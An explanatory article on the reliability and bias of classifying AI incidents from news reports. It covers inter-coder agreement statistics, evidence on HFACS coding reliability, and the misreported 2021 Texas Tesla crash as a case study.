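# Reliability and bias in classifying AI incidents from secondhand reports

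## What it means to classify an AI incident from press reports

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm. For example, a robotaxi injures a cyclist, a scammer clones a daughter's voice to defraud her mother, or police arrest the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. A few laws require companies to report such events, but they cover only a narrow range. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that none of these laws requires anyone to publish the reports. Most statistics on AI incidents are therefore based on press reports.

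The people who run incident databases collect news stories, decide which ones describe an incident, and sort the incidents by kind of harm, cause, severity, and who was harmed. A taxonomy is a fixed set of defined categories, and a coder is the person or language model that assigns them. Other publications also use the totals. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that labels incidents with language models, and lists the 2026 World Disasters Report and Time magazine among the publications that have used the project's output.

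### Three databases

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened to the public in 2020. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide what becomes an incident. The highest incident number on the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page in September 2026 was 1697, which slightly overstates the total because editors retire numbers when they merge duplicates.

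AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is also curated by humans. It began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page, and later became a public resource. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) drew on 1,478 of its entries in March 2026. The repository covers controversies as well as incidents, and includes algorithms that few people would call AI.

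The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses language models to pick out and label entries from a daily feed of world news, with no editor choosing the stories. On 3 December 2026, the OECD's *AIM* page listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, more than eleven times the highest incident number in AIID. The gap comes partly from the automation and partly from the definitions.

### Incident, near harm, hazard

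The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property ..." in which an AI system is implicated, meaning that it played an important role in the chain of events. Because the harm need only be alleged, a complaint in a lawsuit can be enough, and the editors do not rule on whether the claim is true. "Near harm" covers cases in which something outside the system prevented the damage. The editors count an incident if a voice-cloning scammer persuades a victim to transfer money and a bank employee intervenes. They usually do not count one if a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because the system's own safeguard worked.

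The OECD draws the line elsewhere. In the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm must fall into one of four classes:

- injury or harm to health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
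- harm to property, communities or the environment

An event is an AI hazard if the system "could plausibly lead to" such harm but has not yet done so. By this definition, the scam that the bank employee stopped is a hazard.

A hazard need not come close to happening, though. Six of the nine entries AIM showed for 2 December 2026 were hazards, including a Swiss regulator's warning about cyberattacks and Elon Musk's remarks on human extinction. AIID's editors leave such forecasts out of the incident count. They file evidence of a risk without an event as an "issue", a category that *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed after a backlog of such reports built up in the review queue.

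The two databases treat allegations more similarly than their definitions suggest. The OECD's definition refers to actual harm, yet AIM listed as incidents a Dutch company's lawsuit against OpenAI over scraped product data and American parents' lawsuit against Google over AI tools in schools, both based on the plaintiffs' claims. A statement such as "AI incidents doubled" is ambiguous unless readers know which database it uses and, for AIM, whether the total includes hazards.

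### One incident, from the appointment to the bar chart

An Australian patient agreed to let an AI scribe, software that transcribes medical appointments, record a first visit to a urologist. The software added a false claim to the patient's medical record that the patient used psychedelic mushrooms. The Australian broadcaster ABC ran the story on 14 August 2026, and by 18 September it was on the front page of the AI Incident Database as Incident 1695, with "Reportedly" in the title.

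The event became a story only because someone read the record, noticed the mistake and talked to a reporter, and an editor decided it was worth publishing. The same mistake in a record that no patient opens does not appear in any database. This creates selection bias, because some events are more likely than others to be reported in the press.

The story can also contain errors, though nothing suggests that ABC's did. A reporter in such a case relies on what the patient, doctor and vendor are willing to say, and seldom on the software's logs, so the reporter could blame the software for something the doctor typed or name the wrong product. Errors like these in the account of a reported event are called description bias.

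To decide whether a report belongs in the database, AIID's editors then ask whether there is a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. They test causation by asking whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system. Deciding what counts as harm takes judgment. Atherton and McGregor treat a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relies on as a product error. A false drug claim in a patient's file is evidently something more, but many submissions fall near the line between the two.

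The editors also have to decide whether the story describes an event already on file, because a later lawsuit or a regulator's inquiry counts as a further report on the old incident. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives AIID's holdings in March 2026 as 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, about four per incident. Editors who miss a match count the same event twice, while a wrong match leaves an event uncounted. They also have to date the incident, preferably by the day of the harm. If they cannot establish that day, they use a filing date, the date of the first public report or, as a last resort, the publication date of their main source. The incident can therefore be recorded under the wrong year if an appointment took place in one year and the story appeared in the next.

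A coder then labels the entry. One taxonomy used on AIID sorts incidents into seven risk domains, including "misinformation" and "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". This incident could fit the first because the scribe produced a falsehood, or the second because it failed at its only task. Two careful coders could choose different domains without either having misread anything, and they could also disagree about whether the harm was psychological, reputational or both.

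Each label adds one to a category's count in a bar chart. The AI Incident Database's page for this taxonomy shows 109 incidents under misinformation and 261 under system failures, so one disputed case barely changes the totals. A hundred cases with the same ambiguity would change them a great deal if a coder or a language model consistently resolved them the same way.

The last error occurs when a reader mistakes the number of incidents on a chart for the frequency of harm. Mengesha and colleagues separate three things that a raw count combines: how readily people notice and report incidents, how much AI is in use (the exposure), and how often harm occurs per unit of use. If scribe errors in the database double, the scribes may have become worse, clinics may have bought twice as many of them, or reporters may have learned to ask about such errors.

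Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which charts AIID's yearly totals, warns that figures for earlier years keep changing. In September 2026, for instance, AIID's front page carried a new entry, based on a news story from October 2022, about a Kansas police lieutenant who had used a licence-plate reader network to follow his estranged wife.

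### Selection and description, reliability and validity

Researchers who count protests using newspaper reports distinguish selection bias, which arises because some events never make the news, from description bias, which arises when reports describe events inaccurately. The distinction is useful because the two need different remedies. A better source can correct an inaccurate description, but reading the collected stories more carefully can't recover events that were never reported.

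Selection also happens twice, first in the newsroom and then at the database. Atherton and McGregor expect AIID to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to underrepresent harms inside private organisations or in ordinary administration. The database's own selection can skew the record just as much. Between May and July 2026 AIID gained 148 incident numbers, and at least fifteen of them concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of manipulated media around the country's election had led him to search the local press and then work backwards in time. He warns against treating the cluster as a measure of how often such incidents happen there. It does suggest that equally thorough searches elsewhere might find many more incidents.

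Reliability is how far independent coders give the same label to the same material, and validity is how far the label matches what happened. If two coders disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, but both may be wrong even when they agree. For example, two coders who read the ABC story might both record that the software invented the drug claim. They would agree perfectly, but both would be wrong if the urologist had typed it.

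Research on AI incidents mostly measures reliability because the coders have only the articles. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to code incidents from AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, and instructed it to use only the records and the articles they cite and to treat harm alleged in a lawsuit as reported. A human coder then checked 100 incidents and agreed closely with the model. This is good evidence that the model reads articles much as a person does, but not that the articles are accurate. The databases don't establish their accuracy either. The OECD states that it does not independently verify the news in AIM. AIID's editors revise or remove a record when later reporting undercuts the claim that AI was involved, but only if someone publishes that reporting and an editor sees it.

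### Agreement beyond chance

The obvious measure of reliability is the share of cases on which two coders agree. It flatters them whenever a category is rare. Take 100 incidents and two coders who mark, for each, whether it involved physical harm:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Coder A: no | 4 | 88 | 92 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

They agree on 4 + 88 = 92 incidents, or 92%. But each coder says "no" to 92 incidents in 100, and two people who did that at random would agree most of the time too. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, Cohen's kappa:

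κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. Here the chance of two random yeses is 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064, and of two random noes 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.8464, so Pe = 0.8528. Then

κ = (0.92 − 0.8528) / (1 − 0.8528) = 0.0672 / 0.1472 ≈ 0.46

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Chance alone would produce 85.3% agreement here, and the coders exceeded that by 6.7 of a possible 14.7 points, which gives a kappa of 0.46. If physical harm had been common, with 46 joint yeses, 46 joint noes and the same eight disagreements, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.84. Kappa is lower when harm is rare because coders would often both answer no by chance, so their joint noes are weaker evidence of a shared standard.

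Some statisticians object that kappa is too harsh. A trained coder who says that a story about a fake celebrity photo involves no physical harm is not guessing, yet kappa discounts that answer as though it might be luck. This is a good reason not to compare kappas across categories of very different frequency. But anyone who wants a list of physical-harm incidents needs the coders to agree on the "yes" answers, and they agreed on only 4 of the 12 incidents that at least one of them marked.

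The totals don't show this disagreement. Both coders would report eight cases, but only four cases would be on both lists. Publishing the whole table, or the agreement on yeses and on noes separately (50% and about 96% here), gives readers more information than either summary figure.

Rare categories also make kappa unstable. If each coder had said yes to one more of the incidents that only the other had marked, only two of the 200 labels would change, but there would be six joint yeses and six disagreements, and kappa would rise from 0.46 to 0.63. A kappa for a rare harm from a sample of 100 is therefore only a rough estimate.

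Severity poses another problem, because its categories have an order. Ordinary kappa treats a confusion of "low" with "medium" as no better than a confusion of "low" with "high". Weighted kappa gives each kind of disagreement a penalty that grows with distance, adds up the penalties, and compares the sum with what chance would produce:

κw = 1 − (observed penalty / expected penalty)

Linear weights penalize a disagreement in proportion to the distance between the two ratings, while quadratic weights use the square of that distance, so small disagreements count for very little. Suppose two coders rate 100 incidents on a three-step scale and agree on 40 lows, 20 mediums and 10 highs. On another 20 incidents one coder chooses low and the other medium, and on the last 10 one chooses medium and the other high, with each coder giving the higher rating in half of each group. Ordinary kappa is 0.50,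 linear weighted kappa 0.60 and quadratic weighted kappa 0.72. Because the same labels produce all three figures, a weighted kappa means little unless its author names the weights.

Krippendorff's alpha uses the same logic as kappa but is more general. It equals one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it works with any number of coders, with missing labels, and with unordered categories, ordered scales or plain numbers. Alpha's chance baseline comes from all coders' labels pooled together, while kappa's comes from each coder's label frequencies separately. This difference seldom matters much with two coders and a fair number of cases, and in the physical-harm example both measures are 0.46.

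How high is high enough? Krippendorff's usual thresholds are 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. The statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch offered a more generous vocabulary for kappa in 1977:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's label |
|---|---|
| below 0 | poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | almost perfect |

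All these cut-offs, including 0.80, are conventions, and Landis and Koch themselves called their divisions arbitrary. The choice of convention can still change how a result is described. Allmendinger and colleagues compared two language models on five labels and reported kappas from 0.66, the lowest of three runs at naming the organisation that deployed the system, to 0.92. They could describe the whole range as "substantial to almost perfect" in Landis and Koch's terms. Krippendorff's thresholds are meant for alpha, which is nearly identical to kappa here. By those thresholds, 0.66 is just too low to support even a tentative conclusion.

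## Incident codes in aviation and medicine: how far trained coders agree

Airlines, armed forces and hospitals have coded incidents for decades, and their coders usually have more information than a news story provides. Their level of agreement gives a rough idea of what AI incident coders could achieve. Researchers have tested one aviation scheme, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), more often than most other schemes.

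Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed HFACS in the late 1990s and first tried it on military aviation accidents. It builds on the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when failures at several levels of an organisation line up like the holes in slices of cheese. HFACS has 19 categories across four levels. Unsafe acts are what the pilot or operator did wrong, and preconditions are circumstances such as fatigue or bad weather. The other two levels cover supervisors and the organisation as a whole.

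A coder first picks out the causal factors in an accident report, then assigns each one a level and a category. In the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the fishing vessel Katmai, one factor was that the captain kept fishing despite a forecast of severe weather. At the level of unsafe acts, a factor is either a violation, meaning a deliberate breach of a rule, or an error. An error can be a slip in a routine task (skill-based), a bad choice (decision) or a misreading of sensory information (perceptual). "Decision error" seems the natural label for the captain's choice, but because the captain also supervised the crew, a coder could instead record a supervisor's failure to weigh the risk, which belongs to a different level.

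### 125 coders and 95 causes

Ergai (2013), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, ran the most detailed test. The coders were 125 safety professionals from various industries who had just taken a two-day HFACS course. Each of them coded the same 95 one-sentence causal factors, five for every category, which Ergai had extracted from real accident reports. On average, two coders chose the same level for 85% of the factors and the same category for 69%. The kappas, in a version for many coders, were 0.79 for levels and 0.67 for categories, and Krippendorff's alpha gave the same values. Single categories varied much more:

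| Level (kappa) | Categories (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts (0.82) | skill-based error (0.56), decision error (0.46), perceptual error (0.72), routine violation (0.76), exceptional violation (0.63) |
| Preconditions (0.80) | physical environment (0.82), technological environment (0.65), adverse mental state (0.68), adverse physiological state (0.63), physical or mental limitations (0.73), communication, coordination and planning (0.78), fitness for duty (0.73) |
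| Unsafe supervision (0.73) | inadequate supervision (0.51), planned inappropriate operations (0.49), failure to correct a known problem (0.82), supervisory violation (0.53) |
| Organisational influences (0.80) | resource management (0.62), organisational climate (0.80), organisational process (0.69) |

Agreement is at least "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale for all 19 categories, but for nine of them it is too low to support even a tentative conclusion under Krippendorff's thresholds.

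Coders disagreed about how to classify some of the individual statements. In one, a forklift tipped over because its driver had underestimated a container's weight. Of the coders, 73% called this a perceptual error and 20% called it a decision error. Ergai thinks the statement had too little detail to decide between the two, since the driver might have judged the weight by eye or made a bad plan. In another statement, a construction worker smoked marijuana on the job without management's knowledge. Half the coders recorded an exceptional violation, but almost a third coded the consequence of the act, the worker's mental or physiological state, instead of the act itself.

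Two weeks later, 59 of the coders classified the same statements again and chose their original category only 78% of the time. A good part of the disagreement between coders therefore comes from individual coders' inconsistency rather than settled differences of opinion.

These results are probably better than coders would achieve in ordinary work. Ergai had already extracted the causes and rewritten statements that pilot-study respondents often miscoded or found ambiguous. The test also had a smaller share of hard cases than a real set of accidents would. Skill-based errors and decision errors, which both have low kappas, are the most common unsafe acts in most of the industries Ergai reviewed, but each made up only one in 19 test items. Shappell was also one of Ergai's advisers, and HFACS Inc. ran the course.

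### Less favourable tests

Olsen (2011), in *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, tried the scheme in Australian military air traffic control. Four controllers and three human factors specialists trained themselves from a workbook and coded the findings of 14 incident reports. According to Ergai, the controllers agreed on the category 36% of the time and the specialists 35%, about half the rate among the 125 safety professionals. Agreement on the level was 65% among the controllers and 56% among the specialists, so the specialists' knowledge of psychology evidently didn't help them agree.

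The US Department of Defense uses its own version, DOD-HFACS, which adds 147 detailed "nanocodes", such as "checklist error", below the categories. In *A Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the U.S. Department of Defense*, O'Connor (2008) gave 123 naval aviators a summary of either an aeroplane or a helicopter mishap and asked them to choose every nanocode that applied. O'Connor measured agreement on each nanocode with a statistic that is 0 when coders split evenly between yes and no and 1 when they are unanimous. The minimum was set at 0.6, which requires about 89% of the coders to give the same answer.

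Of the nanocodes that the aviators rejected, 72% passed for the aeroplane and 88% for the helicopter. Seven nanocodes for the aeroplane and ten for the helicopter were selected by at least half of the aviators, and none of those passed. O'Connor's explanation is that many codes are easy to reject. If the weather was fine, the equipment worked and nobody was ill, a coder can quickly dismiss 35 nanocodes. The relevant codes are harder to judge because they overlap. For example, the definition of "complacency" mentions an attitude of overconfidence, but "overconfidence" is a separate nanocode.

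O'Connor also compared the aviators with two psychologists who had agreed on a reference list of 21 causes for the aeroplane and 26 for the helicopter. The aviators matched the list significantly more often than chance on only six of the aeroplane causes and nine of the helicopter causes. The psychologists could also be wrong, but this comparison comes closer to testing validity than most studies in the field do.

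Two later studies make it less likely that the aviators disagreed simply because they had too little information or had not talked the case over. O'Connor, Walliser and Philips (2010), in *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, had 22 officers code an interview with someone who had been in the incident. At least half of them agreed on 22.5% of the nanocodes selected as causes. O'Connor and Walker (2011), in *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, divided 204 students into 30 teams and gave each team the evidence collected after a real mishap. At least half of the teams agreed on 91.0% of the unselected nanocodes, but on only 14.6% of the selected ones.

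### How the statistic changes the verdict

The 22 officers had a mean kappa of 0.75 across all the nanocodes, including the many that plainly didn't apply. Many readers would call that good, but the mean can be high even when the officers agreed little on the causes.

The type of kappa may have contributed. Ergai describes it as a "free" kappa, which calculates chance agreement from the number of options alone. For a yes-or-no question, chance agreement is set at 50%, however rare the yeses are. In the previous section's physical-harm example, a free kappa would be 0.84 instead of 0.46. Kappa is supposed to correct for chance agreement, but a free kappa corrects for too little of it when one answer is rare.

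Percent agreement makes coding look more reliable than kappa does. In a study that Ergai reviews, an instructor pilot and an aviation psychologist coded 523 accidents from Taiwan's air force. Their percent agreement on individual categories ranged from 72% to 96.4%, while the kappas ranged from 0.44 to 0.83.

Agreement reached through discussion is different from agreement between coders before they confer. In *A cost–benefit analysis of hospital-wide medication reviews*, a study of drug-related problems in hospital, one pharmacist scored the severity of each problem and another reassessed it. They discussed any discrepancy, and a third pharmacist helped if they could not settle it. This is a sensible way to catch careless mistakes, but it produces only one label per case, so the final labels can't show how often the pharmacists differed at first or whether another pair would have settled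 on the same ones. Another pair might not have, since the 30 military teams each reached a joint answer and still disagreed with one another.

### Is HFACS reliable enough?

Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most reported acceptable reliability. Two of the three reviewers had created HFACS. Burnham (2017), who worked at the US Air Force Safety Center, disputed the conclusion in a letter to the journal that published the review.

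Burnham pointed out that eight of the 14 papers had not specifically examined reliability, and argued that five of the other six found HFACS unreliable. The review counted three studies of the military version as favourable because their overall agreement was acceptable, but those studies had attributed that agreement to how easily coders could reject irrelevant nanocodes. Burnham counted two of the remaining three studies as unfavourable and one, which had only two coders, as favourable.

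Shappell answered that nanocodes "are not HFACS". Organisations write their own to suit their needs, so poor agreement on 147 of them doesn't discredit the 19 original categories. Shappell blamed other poor results on untrained coders, small numbers of accidents, and tests in which coders had to find the causes before classifying them. Shappell also cited the journal version of Ergai's study, in which Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) call HFACS "a reliable method" for coding causes. Ergai had been more cautious in the dissertation, calling HFACS "reasonably reliable" and saying that five categories with low agreement needed further research.

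Shappell is right that the nanocode studies are weak evidence against the original scheme. But Olsen's coders used the original categories, worked from findings the researcher had already identified, and still agreed only about a third of the time. In practice, coders also have to find the causes, so a test that leaves this out measures only part of what a user needs to know. With good training and a clear list of causes, coders agree well enough on the four levels to count accidents by level. They don't agree well enough on several categories, including skill-based and decision errors, to support a claim that one kind of error is becoming more common than the other.

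Burnham reported that the Air Force stopped coding Class C and D ground mishaps in October 2015 because DOD-HFACS was unreliable. Shappell thought reducing the number of nanocodes would have been wiser.

### Harm to patients

The severity of harm looks easier to code than its cause, since a hospital usually knows what happened to the patient. The US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP) has a nine-category severity index, A to I. Category A covers circumstances that could cause an error, B to D cover errors without harm, E to H cover errors with harm, and I covers errors that end in death. Adjacent categories can differ only slightly. In *NCC MERP Definition of medication error severity*, an error belongs in D if the patient needed more monitoring but suffered no harm, and in E if the patient needed treatment and suffered temporary harm.

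The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes another harm scale. In *Accuracy of harm scores entered into an event reporting system*, Abbasi, Adornetto-Garcia and colleagues (2015) asked nurses at a cancer centre to score ten scenarios using two versions of the scale. Their scores were inconsistent, and the researchers warned that the centre's reporting system might misstate the severity of incidents. All the nurses scored the same scenarios, so the disagreement probably came from how they applied the definitions. An AI incident coder choosing between "minor" and "moderate" harm faces the same difficulty, usually without a medical record.

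Surgical reviewers have done better when coding causes. *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization* describes a tool for coding non-technical errors, such as poor communication or leadership, in cases where a surgical patient died. Across 430 deaths, the kappas for four kinds of error ranged from 0.79 for situational awareness to 0.92 for leadership. Overall agreement across the four was 84.9%, with a kappa of 0.69. The overall kappa matters more to anyone who uses all four codes for a case, because coders who agree about leadership can still disagree about communication.

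Analysts using HFACS agreed about as closely on observations from surgery as the 125 safety professionals had. In *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery*, by Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues, three trained analysts classified observations from heart surgery at two hospital systems, with kappas of 0.635 and 0.642. For preconditions alone, the kappas were 0.660 and 0.726.

### What raises agreement

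Coders agree more on coarser categories, partly because merging categories removes disagreements within them. If two coders disagree only about whether a medication error belongs in E or F, merging E to H into one "harm" category makes them agree. Merging can't lower percent agreement. It can raise or lower kappa, because chance agreement rises too, but in Ergai's test kappa rose from 0.67 for the 19 categories to 0.79 for the four levels. If coders disagree between D and E, they still disagree after the merger, now over whether anyone was harmed. Coarse labels are also less useful. An airline can't tell from "unsafe act" whether to change its checklists or how it trains pilots to make decisions.

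Training probably helps coders agree. Cohen and colleagues found higher reliability in studies with more training. O'Connor's aviators had two hours of hands-on training in DOD-HFACS, and O'Connor notes that earlier HFACS studies with acceptable agreement had provided 10 to 16 hours. But those studies used different codes, coders and accidents, so training may explain only part of the difference. A proper test would assign similar coders to short and long courses and give them the same cases.

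There is more direct evidence for redesigning the scheme. Olsen later reviewed more than 20 classification systems in six industries for a doctorate at UNSW, an Australian university, and advised writing a scheme for one domain, limiting its size, and cutting psychological terms and wording that could bias the coder. When Olsen applied this advice to the Australian Defence Force's version of HFACS, reliability improved by more than 20 per cent at every level. Several things changed at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered most.

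Decision rules are a remedy that takes less effort, but there is less evidence for them. *Assessing the impact of human error factors on railway accident severity*, a study of Korean investigation reports, lists typical findings for each category, such as "insufficient training on operational rules" for a training deficiency. A coder marks a category as present only if the report explicitly names a matching finding as a cause or contributing factor. This should reduce disagreement because the coder has little to infer. A similar rule for HFACS, to code the act and ignore its consequences, would have settled many of the answers about the marijuana smoker. However, neither case includes a comparison of coders with and without the rule.

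Revising a coding tool can also lower agreement on some measures. When the surgical tool was refined between two pilot studies, agreement improved on five of the six measures, but kappa for situational awareness fell from 0.89 to 0.79. The second pilot used different deaths, so some of these changes may be due to the cases.

### Investigators' reports and news stories

The Korean rule works because an investigator has already examined the accident and written down its causes. AI incident coders mostly read news stories, in which the cause may be missing, disputed or supplied by one side. This should reduce agreement, at least on causes. The forklift item supports that expectation, since the coders disagreed about a detail that the sentence left out. A story about a chatbot's harmful answer may omit whether the fault lay in the model, the company's settings or the user's instructions, so each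 coder has to infer it.

Coders can also agree more when they have less information. The 125 safety professionals read single sentences, each stating one cause. Ergai cites an earlier estimate that agreement is about 10% lower when coders work from actual reports, where they have to find the causes first. A reporter who presents an incident as having one cause chooses that cause for the coder, much as Ergai did. The 30 military teams had a far more detailed file and agreed on few of the causes.

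Coders working from news stories should therefore agree less on questions the stories leave open, such as why a system failed, and may agree more on points the stories state outright, such as whether someone died, even if the stories are wrong. None of these studies tested this directly by giving the same coders both a news story and an investigator's report on the same accident.

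## A crash first reported as driverless: when the first stories are wrong

On the evening of 17 April 2021, a Tesla Model S ran off a residential road in Spring, a suburb of Houston, Texas, hit a tree and burned, killing both men inside. First responders found one in the front passenger seat and the other in the back, and local police concluded that nobody had been driving. The AI Incident Database still lists the crash, although federal investigators concluded in February 2023 that the owner had been driving, drunk and speeding, with no driver-assistance system on.

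### What the police said

The claim that the driver's seat was empty came mainly from one official, the Harris County constable Mark Herman. A Wired article filed in the AI Incident Database quotes him as "almost 99.9 percent sure". In The New York Times' *2 Killed in Driverless Tesla Car Crash, Officials Say* (2021), Herman cited physical evidence and interviews with witnesses. He said the men's wives had watched them leave minutes earlier, talking about Autopilot, a Tesla system that steers within a lane and controls speed while a driver supervises. KPRC 2's *‘No one was driving the car’* (2021) added a brother-in-law's account, in which the owner backed the car out of the driveway and then "may have hopped in the back seat".

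Some reporters went further and named the system. Fox Business' *Deadly Texas crash involving Tesla worth $80,000 sparks 4-hour fire* (2021) described what deputies believed was "a driverless Tesla on Autopilot". The Associated Press was more careful. Its story, which Fortune ran as *In fatal Tesla crash, ‘no one’ was driving, investigators say* (2021), reported that it was unclear whether the driver-assistance system had been on.

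Two days after the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, tweeted that the data recovered so far showed Autopilot was off and that the street lacked the lane lines the system needs, KPRC 2 reported. Anyone coding the crash that week therefore had conflicting accounts from a constable with no obvious stake in the answer and a company with a large one. The company was right, although it would have been natural to trust the constable.

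### What the investigators found

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, disproved the early account in stages. In May 2021 it described home security footage of the owner getting into the driver's seat and the passenger getting in beside him (NTSB, 2021). Its investigators had also tested a similar car on the same road and found that Autosteer, the steering system Autopilot needs, was not available there. The car was therefore very unlikely to have been using Autopilot.

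The owner could still have climbed into the back after the car left the camera's view. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which controls speed but does not steer, could also have been on. In October the NTSB (2021) ruled out the move to the back seat. Information from the car's event data recorder and damage to the steering wheel showed that someone was in the driver's seat when the car crashed.

Electrek's *Tesla is cleared in highly publicized fatal crash* quotes the final report's passage on cruise control. In tests on that road, cruise control took the car to about 30 mph at most and accelerated it more slowly than the crashed car, which had reached 67 mph. The investigators concluded that cruise control was off too.

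According to CBS News' *NTSB solves mystery of deadly Tesla crash*, the report suggests that the driver's seat was empty because he had moved to the back after the crash. Herman was right about where the bodies lay, but wrongly assumed that both men had been in those seats before the car hit the tree. The driver's blood alcohol was almost twice the legal limit. The NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire* gives the probable cause as excessive speed and failure to control the car, due to alcohol and two sedating antihistamines.

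Engadget's *NTSB* notes that the agency drew on information from Tesla. The investigators also had their own road tests and the damaged recorder, without which relying on Tesla would be a serious weakness.

### The entry in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 337* is titled "Tesla Model S on ACC Crashed into Tree in Texas, Killing Two People", where ACC means adaptive cruise control, the general name for systems like Tesla's. Forbes' *Fatal Tesla Crash In Texas* (2021), one of the entry's sources, had mentioned cruise control only as a possibility. The word "reportedly" appears in the entry's description but not in its title. The claim that the car was on ACC was a reasonable guess in the spring of 2021, since the preliminary report left it open, but the final report contradicts it.

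All nine reports in the entry date from April 2021, though later ones were easy to find. KERA News' *NTSB report says driver was behind wheel at time of Tesla crash* (2021) reported the October finding, and Shepardson and Jin covered the final report for Reuters. AIID's practice of revising records in light of later reporting evidently failed here, either because nobody submitted the later stories or because no editor acted on them. The entry's title and description had not changed by December 2026.

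In April 2026, an automated classifier's label for the crash was "overreliance and unsafe use", in the domain of human-computer interaction, with a human as the main cause. These labels were reasonable given stories about two men who apparently let a car drive itself. The label of human cause matches the final report, but for the wrong reason, so checking only that field would count it as correct.

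By December the classifier had run again on the same nine reports, and no person had corrected the entry. The AI Incident Database's *インシデント 337*, the Japanese version of the entry, shows a second revision that adds "lack of capability or robustness", a fault of the AI system, to the original label. This moved the entry further from the NTSB's findings.

Simon Mylius built a similar tool for labelling AIID's incidents and found that commentary in the source reports contributed to wrong labels (*Scalable AI Incident Classification*, 2025). The tool therefore rates severity from a structured list of the reported harms, without the commentary. Leaving out the commentary would not have helped with the Spring crash, because the false statement was an official's account of the facts.

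### Coding the crash twice

Here is how a coder might fill in the same form from the early stories and from the final report:

| Field | First week's stories | NTSB's final report |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 17 April 2021 | 17 April 2021 |
| Place | Spring, Texas | Spring, Texas |
| Deaths | 2 | 2 |
| Time | 11:25 p.m. | about 9:07 p.m. |
| Person driving | nobody | the owner |
| AI involvement | Autopilot suspected, Tesla denies it | none |
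| Cause | the car missed a curve with nobody at the wheel | speeding, alcohol and sedating antihistamines |
| Responsible party | Tesla, or the owner for misusing Autopilot | the owner, as the driver |
| Risk domain | human-computer interaction | none applies |
| AI incident? | yes | no |

The date, place and number of deaths stay the same. Anyone at the scene could establish them, although CNET's *Elon Musk refutes initial findings from deadly Tesla Model S crash* (2021) put the deaths on Sunday instead of Saturday. Most of the other fields depend on what happened inside the car before the crash, which the police had to infer. Incident taxonomies mainly cover such things because they are meant to help people learn what went wrong and who or what was responsible.

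The last row matters most for statistics because coders who learn that no AI was involved have to remove the incident from the count. If they learn that it was misinformation instead of a system failure, they only change its category. The Spring crash clearly fails AIID's own test of causation.

Two coders working from the first column would agree on every field, unless one of them gave more weight to Musk's denial or the taxonomy let them record uncertainty. A set of incidents coded this way could have a kappa of 1 and still be wrong about the cause of every crash. More coders, better training and clearer definitions would not reveal the problem, because all the coders would have the same stories. A coder with the final report would disagree with them, and that disagreement would reveal the error. An inexpensive test of validity would be to have one group code the early stories about incidents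 that an official body later investigated, have another group code the official findings, and compare the labels field by field.

### Nine articles and one constable

The articles about the Spring crash had essentially three sources on who was driving: Herman and his colleagues, the victims' relatives, and Tesla. Fox Business and CNET both relied on KPRC 2, which relied on Herman and the brother-in-law. Wired took Herman's words from the Wall Street Journal. An entry with nine reports looks better supported than an entry with one, but several of the reports may repeat the same source.

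When three newspapers quote the same official about a crash, the second and third articles add almost no evidence unless their reporters checked the claim some other way. Suppose an official's first account is wrong one time in ten. Three newspapers that repeat it will then all be wrong one time in ten, whereas three officials who examined the wreck separately, and whose errors were unrelated, would all be wrong only once in a thousand cases.

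When several news reports make the same mistake, they may share a source. The New York Times, KPRC 2 and Fox Business all put the crash at 11:25 p.m., more than two hours late, and three reporters are unlikely to have made that error independently. ABC11's *2 dead in fiery Tesla crash in Houston* (2021) put it just after 9 p.m., which suggests that its reporters got the time from a different source. But they too relied on Harris County officials for the claim that nobody was driving.

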